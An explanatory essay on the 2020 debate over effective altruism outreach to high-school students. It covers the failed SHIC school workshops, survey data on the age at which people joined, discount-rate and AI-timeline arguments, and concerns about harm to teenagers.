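# Effective altruism outreach to high schoolers: the case for and against made by Buck Shlegeris and Claire Zabel

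## Who made the argument, and the failed school projects it answered

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and community that uses evidence and reasoning to find the best ways to do good. Many of its members are longtermists, who hold that improving the long-run future, for instance by preventing human extinction, is a key moral priority. This view leads many of them to work on risks from artificial intelligence (AI). EA overlaps with the rationality community, whose members study and practise methods of clearer thinking and have long worried about AI. EA wants more talented people to work on such problems, and its biggest local groups are at top universities. This raises the question of whether it should approach people earlier, while they are still at school.

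Buck Shlegeris (2020), in *Some thoughts on EA outreach to high schoolers*, argued that the effective altruism movement should probably do outreach to high schoolers, or at least that it had given up on the idea too easily. He posted the piece on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, on 13 September 2020, with a note in brackets at the top: "A bunch of these points came from Claire Zabel." He did not specify which points, so readers can't tell which arguments began with her. The first-person anecdotes are his, including one about a workshop he ran. When the Forum gave the post fourth place in its monthly prize, worth $200, Gertler (2020), in *EA Forum Prize*, listed Shlegeris alone as the author.

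Shlegeris and Zabel both had a professional interest in recruitment. In late 2019 Shlegeris was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety, and spent about half his time on recruitment and outreach. This included handling admissions and teaching for workshops that introduced technical people to AI risk. His website later listed him as chief technology officer of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

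Claire Zabel worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder since renamed Coefficient Giving. In *Update from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement-Building team*, published in March 2022, she recalled taking over the funder's longtermist movement-building work in early 2019 from Nick Beckstead, who had been doing it part-time. (The biography on Coefficient Giving's *Claire Zabel* page says she began running the team in 2018.) The team aimed to increase the number of people willing and able to work on longtermist projects, so her opinion of school outreach mattered to anyone who wanted money for it. In the same update, she expected her team to spend more time on projects with high-school students, "largely for the reasons listed here", and linked to Shlegeris's post. This broadly endorses the post but doesn't settle who came up with which ideas. Commenting on the post under her own name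 in January 2021, she added that it is much easier to get a job teaching at a top high school than at a top university, since even fancy high schools mostly hire teachers without PhDs.

### Students for High-Impact Charity

By 2020 a lot of people in the movement had concluded that recruiting at schools didn't work. Shlegeris found that when he suggested it, people often mentioned a couple of published accounts of failed attempts. Much of the evidence in those accounts came from Students for High-Impact Charity (SHIC), which launched in 2016 with a curriculum mainly for 16- to 18-year-olds on comparing charities, choosing between causes and planning a career.

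At first SHIC relied on volunteers to take its material into schools. Catherine Low, a former teacher who managed the project from 2018, described two early versions in *High School EA Outreach* (Low, 2019), a long record of the project. In one, SHIC recruited eleven university students in six countries as go-betweens. One of them used the material with high-school students, and no school club resulted. The other version asked teenagers to start clubs and teach the program to their peers. Ninety-eight prospective leaders had an introductory call.

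The figures after that are less clear. In an interim report on 2016, Students for High-Impact Charity (SHIC) counted about 750 participants, more than 200 of whom had completed the whole pilot. But over the whole time SHIC ran student-led high-school clubs, only 82 students in them filled in the initial survey and 21 filled in the final one. SHIC's staff had reason to think the real figures were about four times higher, which would still mean fewer than a hundred students finished. They had also hoped that student fundraisers would bring in more for effective charities than SHIC cost to run, but five fundraisers in one semester raised $928.

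In October 2017 SHIC's two founders, Barnett and Bullock, announced that they now preferred to shape the long-term plans of a smaller number of students. Volunteers had proved unreliable, especially at collecting data, and the founders no longer believed that dollars raised were a good measure of lasting impact. From January 2018 SHIC sent trained, paid instructors into schools, mostly in Greater Vancouver. The teaching and the data improved, but the instructors still mostly taught ordinary social studies and maths classes. Staff planned to pick out the promising students afterwards.

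A little over half the students had a single session of about 80 minutes. It began with a "giving game", in which the class compared three or four charities and decided which would receive a real donation. It then covered the main ideas of effective altruism, usually without using the name. The other students typically had three sessions, which also included an exercise in ranking causes and a discussion of careers. Bullock and Low (2019) report in *SHIC Will Suspend Outreach Operations* that SHIC ran 106 workshops in 2018, reaching 2,580 participants at 40 institutions, most of them high schools. A quarter of the schools SHIC contacted booked at least one workshop. Of the 20 teachers who answered a survey, 19 were satisfied or very satisfied.

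The students' own answers were also partly encouraging. Bullock, Low and colleagues (2018), in *Students for High-Impact Charity*, asked students to name a charity before the longer workshops, and 1 of the 325 who did so picked one that SHIC counted as effective. Afterwards 84 of 131 did, though the instructors had just been talking about those charities. Answers to most of the questions about knowledge and attitudes improved slightly. Students' stated intention to pick a career in which they could do the most good did not change significantly, perhaps because they had already rated it highly. That result is discouraging if the main hope for school outreach is that it changes careers.

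So SHIC adopted a harder test, which was whether students would attend more sessions in their own time. It improvised a first attempt at the end of the 2017–18 school year, but too few students were interested to hold an advanced workshop. In the autumn, staff planned the advanced sessions properly and mentioned them during school visits. According to Bullock and Low, 1,396 students were eligible to hear about the sessions and SHIC sent out 508 invitations. Seventeen students expressed interest, and five came to the workshop in November, about one for every hundred invitations. Two of those five came back in December. Low's later compilation gives 392 invitations and the same attendance.

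Some of this was bad luck or bad logistics. The December session began on a Sunday morning in cold, heavy rain. Email is a poor way to reach teenagers, and the staff thought it inappropriate to message them on social media. Bullock and Low suspected that, to some extent, their follow-up methods were weak, the students were busy, and the students had been less interested than their survey answers implied. They still thought educational outreach could work in some form. But they had missed the target they cared about most, which made it harder to persuade donors to fund SHIC, and its parent organisation, Rethink Charity, had other projects that could use the staff. They wound the workshops down in the spring of 2019. Low told a disappointed reader that the team and its funders had asked whether SHIC was worth continuing compared with other uses of their time and money, and had concluded "probably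 not".

Baxter Bullock, the co-founder, was less gloomy. He wrote in Low's compilation that SHIC stopped because its staff couldn't see how much impact they were having, and that they had never concluded there was none. The choices that matter, such as what to study or what to do with an inheritance, come years after the workshop. This is a fair point, since nobody can observe a 16-year-old's future career. But any school program could be defended the same way, including a useless one, so the defence doesn't help a funder choose between them.

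### The other attempts

Apart from SHIC, the project in the compilation that reached the most people was the Run to Better Days, a relay of about 1,000 kilometres that volunteers, mostly medical students, ran each year along the Australian coast. They stopped at schools on the way to give talks based on Peter Singer's book *The Life You Can Save*. Since 2012 they had spoken to 35,000 people, roughly 70% of them high schoolers, and given away about 2,500 copies of the book. The organisers knew of two listeners, both university students, whom a talk had significantly affected. The run had more effect on the runners, seven of whom signed the Giving What We Can pledge to donate a share of their income. The organisers admitted that they had mostly not followed up with their audiences, so they will have missed some effects. But when they checked the pledge's membership list for about 30 people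 who had seemed keen, they found no new names.

Members of Yale's EA group taught 50-minute classes to a total of about 70 high schoolers visiting the university. Most said afterwards that they would like to pursue EA further, but Jessica McCurdy, who ran the classes, thought it unlikely that any of them had retained much.

In 2016 and 2017, before SHIC had paid instructors, Low taught three 16-hour courses on effective altruism to a total of 41 senior students at the private girls' school in New Zealand where she worked. The students redirected around NZ$10,000 of school fundraising to EA-recommended charities and persuaded the cafeteria to adopt Meatless Mondays. Two stayed visibly interested. One became vegan and gave up plans for medical school to study microbiology, intending to work on global public health risks. The other started volunteering for EA New Zealand a year after she graduated.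 Low believed the two probably would not have got involved without the course.

Two out of 41 is a small number, but it is a far better rate than anyone else in the compilation had. This success persuaded SHIC to try visiting instructors. After the Vancouver results, Low changed her mind about what had caused the earlier success. She now thought it had depended on her already knowing the students and being around to support and remind them after the course.

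Brenton Mayer, who had helped run the Australian relay and by then worked at the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, added up the projects' results. The projects had taken more than five years of full-time work. They had led three students to join university groups or change career plans when they otherwise would not have, mostly thanks to Low. Another 10 to 20 had cut down on meat or started fundraisers, and less than $20,000 had been raised for recommended charities. Mayer called this "pretty poor" compared with running a university group, and people who read that understandably stopped thinking about schools.

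### What Shlegeris thought the failures showed

Shlegeris didn't dispute these results, but he thought people had drawn the wrong lesson from them. The projects had mostly been short and had barely selected their audience except by age, so he thought their failure had little to do with teenagers. He predicted that the results would be about as lackluster if someone took a few hundred random university students, picked out the ones who seemed most suited to EA, and gave them a few hours of talks. He argued that university groups do well because the big ones can choose from thousands of students at universities that have already selected for traits like intellectual curiosity, and that nobody has ever judged university outreach by how it does without those advantages.

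He gave no figures for this, only his impression that people had tried such things with older audiences and been disappointed. The Australian relay offers a rough check. About 10,000 of its listeners were not high schoolers (they included university classes, Rotary clubs and conferences of doctors). The organisers could name two of these listeners whom the talks had significantly affected, which is better than none among the teenagers but still very few.

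Low's courses suggest that time and a continuing relationship matter a lot, but they provide much weaker evidence for the other half of his diagnosis, selecting for talent. Low hadn't selected her students for talent, although a private school is already a somewhat selected population. One SHIC staff member, replying to a question under Low's compilation, had compared the Vancouver schools by eye and seen no clear connection between a school's ranking and its students' interest in the advanced workshops, but five attendees were too few to show much of a pattern. Picking a good school is also a cruder filter than picking individual students, which none of the larger projects had managed to do before the teaching began.

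The people who ran the failed projects had already partly reached the same conclusion. Low wrote in 2019 that outreach could be effective if it attracted highly promising students to a longer program, perhaps with the help of a well-known university's name. Mayer wanted to see data from SPARC, a selective American summer program, and said that good results there would probably persuade him about very targeted outreach but leave him doubtful about the general kind. McCurdy replied to Shlegeris that she agreed high schoolers were not a lost cause and that more targeted outreach seemed promising. Shlegeris was mainly arguing against readers who had concluded from the failure of classroom workshops that high schoolers in general were not worth reaching.

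Instead, he wanted the movement to treat teenagers more like older recruits. He thought it should look for places with an unusually high concentration of people who might contribute to important causes, work with them over weeks or months, and let them get to know others with the same interests. SPARC and its European counterpart ESPR were the only examples he knew of that came close, and he thought their story looked nothing like SHIC's. He saw no good reason to expect less from high schoolers than from university students if outreach was done this way. He also listed various downsides to working with younger people, but wrote that none seemed decisive to him.

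## The case for reaching talented teenagers early, and the survey evidence

If short talks to unselected audiences are a poor test at any age, it is fairer to compare EA groups at top universities with SPARC and ESPR, which look for teenagers with a record of talent in science or maths, such as in Olympiads. Shlegeris knew a fair number of their former students who now worked directly on the movement's top priorities. But he admitted that it was hard to compare SPARC's success rate with that of, say, Yale's EA group, or to determine what effect SPARC had had.

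Commenters' estimates of the programs' success varied too widely to settle the question. One commenter on the post couldn't think of anyone in the UK or EU who had attended these programs or SHIC and now worked full-time on EA, and suggested a conversion rate below 1%. Others replied that at least a couple of people at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had attended one, and that most of the European program's students were too young to have jobs, since it had started only in 2016. Another commenter had looked at similar programs and was excited about the career path of one participant in three, but acknowledged having had an incentive to be optimistic and not knowing how much of this the programs had caused.

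A survey that Zabel and her colleague Eli Rose carried out in late 2020 provides better evidence about the university groups. Rose reports in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received 40 to 55% of the credit that respondents gave to EA groups for increasing their expected impact. This fits the view that it is worth recruiting where talent is concentrated. But Princeton and MIT are also very selective, and Rose named them as places where groups might have achieved much more. A talented student body doesn't seem to be enough for a group to succeed, though the comparison is harder to interpret because some groups were newer than others.

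Shlegeris conceded that able people are less concentrated in high schools than in colleges and that their ability is probably harder to assess, though he thought talent was as concentrated at a few schools as at top colleges. When a commenter suggested focusing on British schools that produce many influential people, another replied that a school like Eton selects for future influence, not interest in EA. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours agreed with Shlegeris that people had become too negative about outreach to schools, and wanted another organisation to try it. He still preferred top universities on average, partly because they had a track record.

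### What an earlier start might add

Shlegeris had the impression that people get harder to recruit as they age, at least once they reach their thirties. If so, recruiting might be even easier below the age at which most of the movement's efforts begin, although he was sure this stopped being true at some point and didn't know whether anyone could recruit a ten-year-old. He also thought that early outreach might reach some people before it was too late to recruit them. That would increase a program's counterfactual impact, which is the difference it makes compared with what its participants would have done without it. The program would gain recruits who would otherwise have settled on something else, instead of just recruiting students a few years before they would have joined an EA group at university anyway.

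He found some support in the EA Survey, a large questionnaire open to anyone in the movement. He read it as showing that people recruited earlier change their minds more often about which cause to prioritise, and so probably end up in important causes more often. He noted that this conclusion assumes EA helps people choose causes well. The pattern could also arise because someone who joined at 17 has had longer to change their mind than someone now the same age who joined at 25.

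Todd suspected that he and Shlegeris disagreed mainly about thinking skills. Shlegeris believed that the EA and rationality communities have tools that make people better at thinking in general and might vastly increase what they achieve, and that people who start practising young might become more skilled than late starters ever do. Claire Zabel's 2022 update gave examples of such tools, including rough expected-value calculations, reasoning with probabilities, and noticing wishful thinking. Todd thought the tools were useful but, for most people, not radically better than smart self-help books or following successful people in Silicon Valley. Neither Todd nor Shlegeris had measurements. One commenter, who had read a long series of essays on rationality at about 14 and gone to a workshop before university, thought both would have had less effect later.

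The career of Neel Nanda, a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, supports both sides a little. Asya Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) quotes his account. At 14 he discovered EA and LessWrong, the rationality community's main website, through Harry Potter fan fiction. At 17 or 18 he went to ESPR, where he absorbed ideas about ambition and clear thinking and got to know people in the community. Yet at Cambridge he still expected to go into finance and considered AI safety "kind of weird and vague". He changed course after joining the university's EA group, talking to an adviser at 80,000 Hours and spending a year on internships. ESPR may well have mattered a lot, but so did what came after. Bergal, who works on the grantmaking team that Zabel used to run, says she chose such stories partly to illustrate her case.

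Several readers thought choice of degree was the strongest reason to start early. Peter Hurford, who had thought a fair amount about SHIC's results, said that people who hear about EA before college can plan their subject and internships around it and avoid a harder switch later. Others said they kept meeting members of the movement who regretted what they had studied. Hurford had heard about EA halfway through college and felt caught off guard, but even with hindsight he wasn't sure what he would have done differently.

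Todd doubted that the movement had much to tell a 16-year-old. Most of its advice, such as going to a prestigious university, doing internships and taking quantitative subjects to keep options open, is good but widely known. But he believed few people know that, when they choose a cause or charity, some options are over a hundred times better than others by their own values. One reader replied with more specific suggestions, such as steering would-be scientists towards economics or computer science, and telling would-be doctors that they will make little difference if someone equally good would have taken their place. Todd thought maths or physics was the safer choice at school, because a maths graduate can move into an economics PhD but an economics graduate can't easily switch to maths. He agreed that the point about medicine was not common knowledge. He also thought four extra years to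 consider causes and learn about one would be pretty useful, which is a better argument for early outreach than any tip about degrees.

Shlegeris's remaining reasons were practical. Younger people often have more free time, especially between school and college, and fewer organisations compete for their attention. Jessica McCurdy, who had taught the visiting high schoolers at Yale, objected that the students a prestigious program would attract are often extremely busy, though less so in the summer. This is a reason to run summer programs rather than term-time clubs. Shlegeris added that recruiters of the same quality might find teenagers easier to convert, since teenagers have lower standards for whether someone is knowledgeable or interesting. This may be true, but those lower standards also make teenagers easier to mislead, which is in tension with the hope of teaching them to think better.

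### A show of hands

At a workshop he ran for a small group of fairly new longtermists, Shlegeris asked who had heard of EA before they were 18, and he recalled about two thirds raising their hands. Most of the other dedicated people he had asked wished they had heard of it earlier and thought this would have increased their impact.

This proves little because the group was small, he was recalling the count from memory, and people at a workshop are not a random sample of the movement. He presented it only as an anecdote, and Todd said the sample didn't look representative. In the 2019 EA Survey, fewer than 5% of respondents had first heard of EA before 18, according to David Moss, who did the analysis.

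Even a perfectly accurate count would give only the share of committed people who had heard about EA at school, since people who heard about it at 16 and weren't interested were not there to be counted. A recruiter wants to know what share of the people who hear about EA at school become committed, and how many of those would have done so anyway.

### The Open Philanthropy survey

Rose and Zabel had a much better sample of committed people. Their survey ran from September 2020, the month the post appeared, to November. They asked advisers in fields such as AI safety and biosecurity to recommend people with especially promising careers in longtermist work, preferably people who had come to their attention since mid-2017, and Zabel then adjusted the list. Open Philanthropy offered each person $200 to complete a questionnaire that probably took about three hours. Of the 242 people invited, 217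 responded, a very high rate.

Open Philanthropy asked people at what age they had first learned about "EA/EA-adjacent ideas", which included longtermism and parts of the rationality community's thinking. The median was 20 and the mean about 21. Twenty-seven per cent had come across the ideas by 18, and 9% by 16. The results hardly changed when Rose gave more weight to the people whose careers the advisers thought most valuable.

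So even in this group, most people started at university age. But the share of early starters looks higher than in the movement at large, where Moss found that under 5% had heard of EA before 18. Some of that gap probably comes from the surveys' wording, because a teenager who had found LessWrong but never heard of EA would count as an early starter only in the Open Philanthropy survey. Only one respondent mentioned a secondary-school class as a first contact, so the figures mostly describe teenagers who found the ideas another way, such as through a friend, a book or a website. These teenagers may differ a lot from those a program seeks out.

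The survey also asked what age would have been best for hearing about the ideas, and why. These answers favoured schools much more clearly, with a mean and median of about 16 in the results Open Philanthropy published. Many respondents wished they had known before university because it would have affected what they studied. Some wanted to have done their soul-searching by then so they could make better use of university. Others had already been interested in ethics before 16, and a few of them remembered being dissatisfied with what conventional volunteering or charity achieved.

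The figure of 16 is approximate, and it is safest to read it as "before university". People answered in their own words, and Rose turned the answers into numbers, taking the middle of any range, so "in high school" became 16. Six people said something like "the earlier the better", which he arbitrarily counted as 12, and three said they should have heard at birth. Leaving out the six raises the median only to 16.5.

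Only five people, about 3% of those who answered, wished they had heard about EA two to four years later. Three of the five had first heard about it by 18, about 6% of everyone who had heard that young. This is mildly reassuring about early contact, but three people is a tiny number and, as Rose acknowledged, the sample consists mainly of success stories. Someone who met EA at 16, found it alienating and never came back had almost no chance of being invited to take the survey.

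Hindsight may also have biased the answers. Rose thought that respondents might want to appear to have always been sympathetic to the ideas, or might remember their younger selves as thinking more like their present selves than they did. After allowing for this, he still thought the answers gave him meaningful reason to be more hopeful about high-school outreach. A modest update seems fair, but people who are glad they found something usually wish they had found it sooner, and we can't tell from that whether they would have listened. To find out, researchers would need a comparison group, such as similar teenagers who did and didn't get a place on a program, and would need to follow both groups whether or not they stayed in touch with the movement.

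A second survey, in 2023, gives a little information about actual programs for teenagers. Bergal's team asked 329 people who were doing or likely to do work on catastrophic risks to name the four biggest influences on their careers, without suggesting any. Eighty-two named a university group, seven named ESPR and six named the Atlas Fellowship, a scholarship and summer program for high-school students that started in 2022. University groups reach far more people than a summer camp, so seven is not obviously a bad result. Some of those who named Atlas may not have been students there. Aric Floyd, who also appears in Bergal's article, taught at Atlas and met a colleague there who later hired him at 80,000 Hours. Bergal warned that some respondents came through organisations that do this kind of recruitment, and that people answering a funder's survey may have had the funder's grantees in mind.

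### Age and engagement in the EA Survey

The EA Survey has the advantage of including people who are only slightly involved. Respondents rate their own engagement from 1 to 5. Todd pointed out that in the 2019 data, people who gave themselves a 5 had first heard of EA at a median age of 22 and a mean of 24, so most of them had not heard of it in high school. Average engagement was highest among those who got involved at 20.

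He also said at first that people who joined at 18 were no more engaged than people who joined at 40, which would have seriously weakened Shlegeris's case. Rose then looked at the data and found a mistake. People who joined at about 18 were substantially more engaged than those who joined at 40, and so were those who joined between 15 and 17. Todd called this an update in favour of outreach to young people.

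The practical alternative to recruiting high schoolers is recruiting undergraduates, so Moss's figures for those ages are more relevant than a comparison with 40-year-olds. People who joined at 18 or 19 were about as engaged as those who joined at 21, slightly below the peak, and people who joined at 17 resembled those who joined at 22 or 23. Those who joined at 16 looked more like people who joined in their thirties, but so few joined at 15 or 16 that the estimates were very uncertain. On these numbers, the last year or two of school looks about as good a time to recruit people as the later years of university, and there is no sign that recruiting them even younger works better.

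The next survey round had similar results. Moss (2021), in *EA Survey 2020*, grouped respondents by how long they had been in the movement and found that engagement peaked at a joining age of around 20 in each group. Among the 807 people who had joined between 2017 and 2019, being younger was associated with somewhat higher engagement after he controlled for factors such as location and student status. The sample was mostly adults, so these results are better evidence about the difference between 22 and 35 than between 16 and 20.

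Most people join effective altruism after their teens. The median age at first getting involved was 24 in Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* and again in the 2022 and 2024 rounds. In the 2024 data, the average joining age rises from around 25 for people who joined in the movement's early years to around 28 for recent joiners. The movement may be recruiting older people than it used to. But when the same pattern appeared in 2020, Rethink Priorities suggested it could arise because older members are more likely to drop out, so the early members who remain are disproportionately those who joined young.

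### What the correlations can and can't show

The peak at 20 might reflect where the movement has put its effort rather than the best age to recruit people. Someone who gets interested at 20 can often join a university group that week, while a 16-year-old usually has nowhere to go. If that explains the difference, a good program for teenagers might remove it. Todd raised this possibility himself. Moss was doubtful, because the pattern also appeared among people who had joined years earlier. They had since passed through the ages that the community caters for, but those who had joined very young were still less engaged on average. He allowed that the welcome people get at the start might matter a great deal, but couldn't see why it would.

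The effects of age are also hard to separate from the effects of time. If people who joined at 20 in 2015 are more engaged than people who joined at 20 in 2019, the reason could be their four extra years in the movement, their being four years older, or something particular to the people who joined in 2015. Comparing only people who joined in the same year rules out some of these explanations, but those who joined at 16 are still four years younger today than those who joined at 20. This matters because the survey's engagement scale gives working at an EA organisation as an example of being very highly engaged, and few students have had the chance to do that.

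Dropout could distort the comparison in either direction. Suppose 100 people get involved at 16 and 100 at 20. Eighty of the younger group leave, and the 20 who stay are all highly engaged. Forty of the older group leave, and 30 of the 60 who stay are highly engaged. A survey of current members would find that everyone who joined at 16 was highly engaged, compared with half of those who joined at 20, even though the older group produced more highly engaged people. The EA Survey can't rule out something like this, because most people who have left don't fill it in.

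The data count against a strong claim on either side. Plenty of highly engaged members started at 17 or 18, so teenagers who join don't reliably lose interest, and most highly engaged members didn't start at school, so starting then is clearly not necessary. But a funder choosing between a summer camp and another university organiser needs to know how many additional people each would bring in for the money, and what those people would go on to do. Todd said he used engagement only because it was the survey's best proxy for impact, and that a better analysis would look at the age people joined and whether they later made valuable career changes.

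## The case against: delay, lost commitment, harm and consent

A program for teenagers takes longer to produce results than a university group does. Shlegeris himself listed this as a downside, noting that high-school students are on average four years younger than university students. The delay matters most to people who think an hour of work on the movement's priorities does much more good now than it will later. He expressed this as a yearly discount on the value of future work.

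At a discount of 10% a year, the four-year wait makes someone recruited in the first year of high school worth 0.9⁴, or about 66%, as much as someone recruited in the first year of college. The high school program therefore has to spend about a third less per recruit to do equally well. Shlegeris thought it plausible that recruiting high schoolers was 35% cheaper, which is almost exactly the break-even point, but he gave no cost figures to support this.

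The answer depends heavily on the discount rate. At 30% a year the younger recruit is worth 0.7⁴, or about 24%, and the school program would have to be about 76% cheaper. It looks worse still if some recruits lose interest before they start work. Suppose that 70% of them stay involved through university:

| Yearly discount | Value of a recruit four years younger | Value if 70% stay involved | Saving per recruit needed to break even |
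|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66% | 46% | 54% |
| 30% | 24% | 17% | 83% |

Only the 66% is Shlegeris's figure. The 30% discount and the 70% retention are illustrations, not estimates.

The table probably undervalues school outreach, for two reasons. It compares a 14-year-old with an 18-year-old, but ESPR's first camp took 16- to 19-year-olds, according to the commenter Jan Kulveit. Recruiting a student one year before university keeps 90% of the value at the lower discount rate and 70% at the higher one. Undergraduates also lose interest, so if 90% of them stayed involved and 70% of the school recruits did, the right multiplier would be 0.7/0.9, or about 78%.

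### What short AI timelines do to the sum

Many people in the movement now expect AI to transform society much sooner than they did in 2020, which makes the delay a bigger drawback. If the transformation happens before a recruit has started work, most of the value of recruiting them may be lost.

How much this matters depends on whose forecast you use. Toby Ord (2026), in *Broad timelines*, puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, with a median date of 2038. By "transformative AI" he means, roughly, AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. He reasons that a project that takes five years to produce results keeps 80% of its value, since there is a 1 in 5 chance that the results come too late. This is equivalent to a constant discount of a little over 4% a year.

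Ord also describes the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for short timelines. It implies a 28% chance of transformative AI during the current US presidential term and a 35% chance during the next one. So someone who starts work in early 2029 has a 72% chance of being in time, and someone who starts in early 2033 has a 37% chance. The four-year delay cuts the expected value roughly in half, which is equivalent to a discount of about 15% a year. (This is a rough conversion, and it assumes that work done after that point is worth nothing.)

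On either forecast, the risk of being too late isn't enough by itself to produce a discount of 30% a year. But Ord expects AI safety and governance to become less neglected, which makes early work more valuable and raises the discount. *The short timelines strategy for AI safety university groups* (2025) already reflects this, recommending that organisers give priority to graduate students and skilled researchers who could have a meaningful impact within two to three years. A commenter replied that undergraduates often look more promising than graduate students over that period, but nobody in the exchange suggested prioritising high schoolers.

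Benjamin Todd, however, told 80,000 Hours in a May 2026 interview that students should generally focus on scenarios in which AI takes somewhat longer to develop, because they will be much more able to help by then. He thought someone with ten years' experience in government might be able to do 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate. Oscar Delaney, in *What timelines to act on* (2026), likewise thinks high-schoolers should focus more on longer timelines, and adds that nobody can rush community building at the end if it turns out there was time for it.

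This advice makes sense for a 16-year-old but is weaker for a funder, who can look for 26-year-olds instead. A funder can still justify spending something on teenagers in case AI develops more slowly, especially since Ord thinks the people working on AI risk probably neglect projects that take more than five years to produce results. But that spending has become harder to justify since Shlegeris wrote. Todd himself said in the interview that shorter timelines had strengthened the case for working directly on AI rather than building effective altruism, which he called a more indirect approach.

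### Whether recruits stay, and whether they meant it

Shlegeris's calculation left out value drift, the loss or change of a person's commitments over time. Peter Hurford raised this in the comments, where he said he thought one of the hardest parts of school outreach would be keeping people engaged through four years of college, before they could have any direct impact. Todd agreed, and complained that the post hadn't emphasised this much. A recruiter can talk to a college student about moving to a city with a big EA community or taking a job at an EA organisation, and those steps tend to keep people involved. A recruiter talking to a high schooler has to hope that the student joins a group at university.

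The data on value drift are patchy. *Empirical data on value drift*, an informal count of people in the movement, found that roughly half had drifted over five years. Most of the people its author spoke to had once been very confident that they would stay altruistic. For many of them, a life change such as leaving university for a job or moving city was a large factor, and anyone recruited in high school still has several such changes ahead.

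Todd (2020) was more optimistic in *More empirical data on 'value drift'*, published two weeks before Shlegeris's post. He measured how many people dropped out rather than whose values had changed, and his new samples led him to lower his estimate of the dropout rate for highly engaged people. He put the recent rate in one closely involved group at about 3% a year.

At the first of these rates, about 57% of people would remain after four years, and at the second about 89%, so 70% is a plausible figure. But neither sample was made up of people recruited at school. Todd also had the impression that people mostly drop out in their earlier years of involvement, which for someone recruited at school are the years before they do any work.

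The obvious remedy is to direct recruits to a university group. McCurdy thought much of the value would come from getting students to join or start a group at their university. This worked for Neel Nanda, who went from ESPR to the EA group at Cambridge. But Todd concluded that the movement should ideally make its university groups good before reaching out to high schoolers.

Hurford's other worry was that recruiters might not be able to tell who was interested. He thought typical good students put a lot of effort into getting authority figures to like them, and could enthusiastically endorse EA views they don't hold strongly. This would make a program look more successful than it was. SHIC's results in Vancouver fit this quite well, since its students gave encouraging survey answers but almost none came to the advanced workshop.

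In the discussion of Low's compilation, a former student ambassador for SHIC disputed McCurdy's remark that high schoolers usually just believe what you say. Students at the ambassador's fairly selective school were more sceptical than expected. Some eighth graders asked whether buying less factory-farmed food would just make it cheaper, with no net effect on supply.

Even a student who sincerely agrees may gain little from outreach if Todd is right that EA has little to tell a 16-year-old beyond common advice. Marisa Jurczyk worried that high schoolers might blindly follow 80,000 Hours' recommendations into work they disliked or weren't good at. She thought the risk was greater at that age because students know less about their own skills and interests.

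Picking the right students is also harder, and Hurford thought this applied to judging their altruism and ambition as well as their talent. An Olympiad medal is good evidence that someone can do maths, but it isn't evidence of whether they want to help others.

The commenter Peter Janicki objected to treating recruitment as all or nothing. A student who never joins the movement might still remember that some donations do more good than others, or that animals can suffer. This is true, and it is a reason not to count everyone who drifts away as a failure. But it is a weak defense of a program that costs a lot per student and that its funders mainly hope will produce careers.

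### Effects on the teenagers themselves

The objections so far are about whether outreach is a good use of money. Shlegeris also worried that getting involved too early might be bad for people, and most of his concerns were about the rationality community rather than EA.

He thought rationalist ideas could make people feel isolated and alienated from society. He saw some good in that, but a teenager who feels this way may lose the motivation to slog through "various dumb systems" and end up with worse grades or a worse college place. He had also seen the community "really mess people up", to the point where they decided to do things like become monks. He said he didn't have this last concern about EA, but he did think people who got into EA sometimes stopped doing things like maths for fun because they felt they ought to be learning about AI safety instead. Someone who does this at 15 might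 never explore in depth the ideas that would have made them a better thinker, which would defeat much of the purpose of starting early.

On disorientation about AI risk, he pointed to an essay by Anna Salamon, one of the leaders of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning. In *Reality-Revealing and Reality-Masking Puzzles*, Salamon (2020) drew on twelve years of conversations with "small hundreds" of people who were coming to take seriously the idea that AI might radically transform the world. She guessed that this was often more disruptive than losing a childhood religion. People who lose their faith may briefly be unsure whether getting out of bed is still worthwhile, because their reasons for doing so were tied to God. Similarly, people who became convinced that AI could decide humanity's future wondered whether they were still allowed to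 buy hot cocoa, or why they should care about their PhD. Some decided to defer to a random person at an AI safety organisation about their own career.

Salamon thought CFAR's teaching had contributed to this. One of its classes used to discourage people from saying "I'm studying for my exam because I'm a college student" and have them name the outcome they wanted instead. The exercise can be useful, but acting on social roles also protects people from rash decisions, and she thought CFAR had sometimes weakened that protection along with other ordinary defences against bad ideas. A 16-year-old probably has fewer other defences to rely on.

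She wasn't writing about teenagers, however. Shlegeris suggested that younger people might be more vulnerable, but he had no data on it. Salamon also thought people could be helped, partly by talking to others who had been through the same thing.

Some people who replied to her essay described recovering. Ben Pace, who had read the rationality community's essays at about 14, said he had some strange years at university, when he only wanted to spend time with people who cared about existential risk. For about six months he began meetings with friends by listing 10 to 15 possible topics and trying to rank them by usefulness, which put a lot of people off. He later considered these problems transitional and thought the overall effect on his life was strongly positive. Another commenter let herself be argued into EA and took a job she really didn't like, until a D. H. Lawrence novel changed her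 mind. She later returned to longtermist work on her own terms.

In his reply, Kaj Sotala traced his own trouble to guilt and feelings of worthlessness that he already had. He suspected that people with such feelings are both more attracted to these ideas and more easily harmed by them. If he is right, a summer program that selects teenagers by their enthusiasm may pick some of those most at risk.

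A Forum user put several people who had found EA young in a group chat and asked whether it had been good for them. Most of the answers were positive. One person, who had come across the ideas at 13, thought life would have been a lot worse without them. Another had few friends for most of his life but now had many. A third had moved out at 17 and gone to live near people from the two communities at 18. Life immediately improved, but this person thought it was almost always bad to belong to only one community. One woman had found it alienating that everyone she talked to took utilitarianism for granted, and exhausting to keep defending her own beliefs. A professor who had read Peter Singer's argument at school feared that young people could become quite unhappy if they took the idea of maximising too far.

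These are the people who stayed in touch, so anyone EA had badly hurt was unlikely to be in the chat. Nanda described an incredibly positive experience at ESPR but also knew people who had had pretty negative experiences, much more from the rationality side than from EA. McCurdy thought the risks of pure rationality outreach outweighed its benefits. She was more optimistic about teaching mainly EA, with some rationality concepts, and thought a curriculum could protect students' hobbies by explaining why they matter. Her view seems right but incomplete, because Shlegeris valued early outreach partly for the thinking tools, many of which come from the rationality side.

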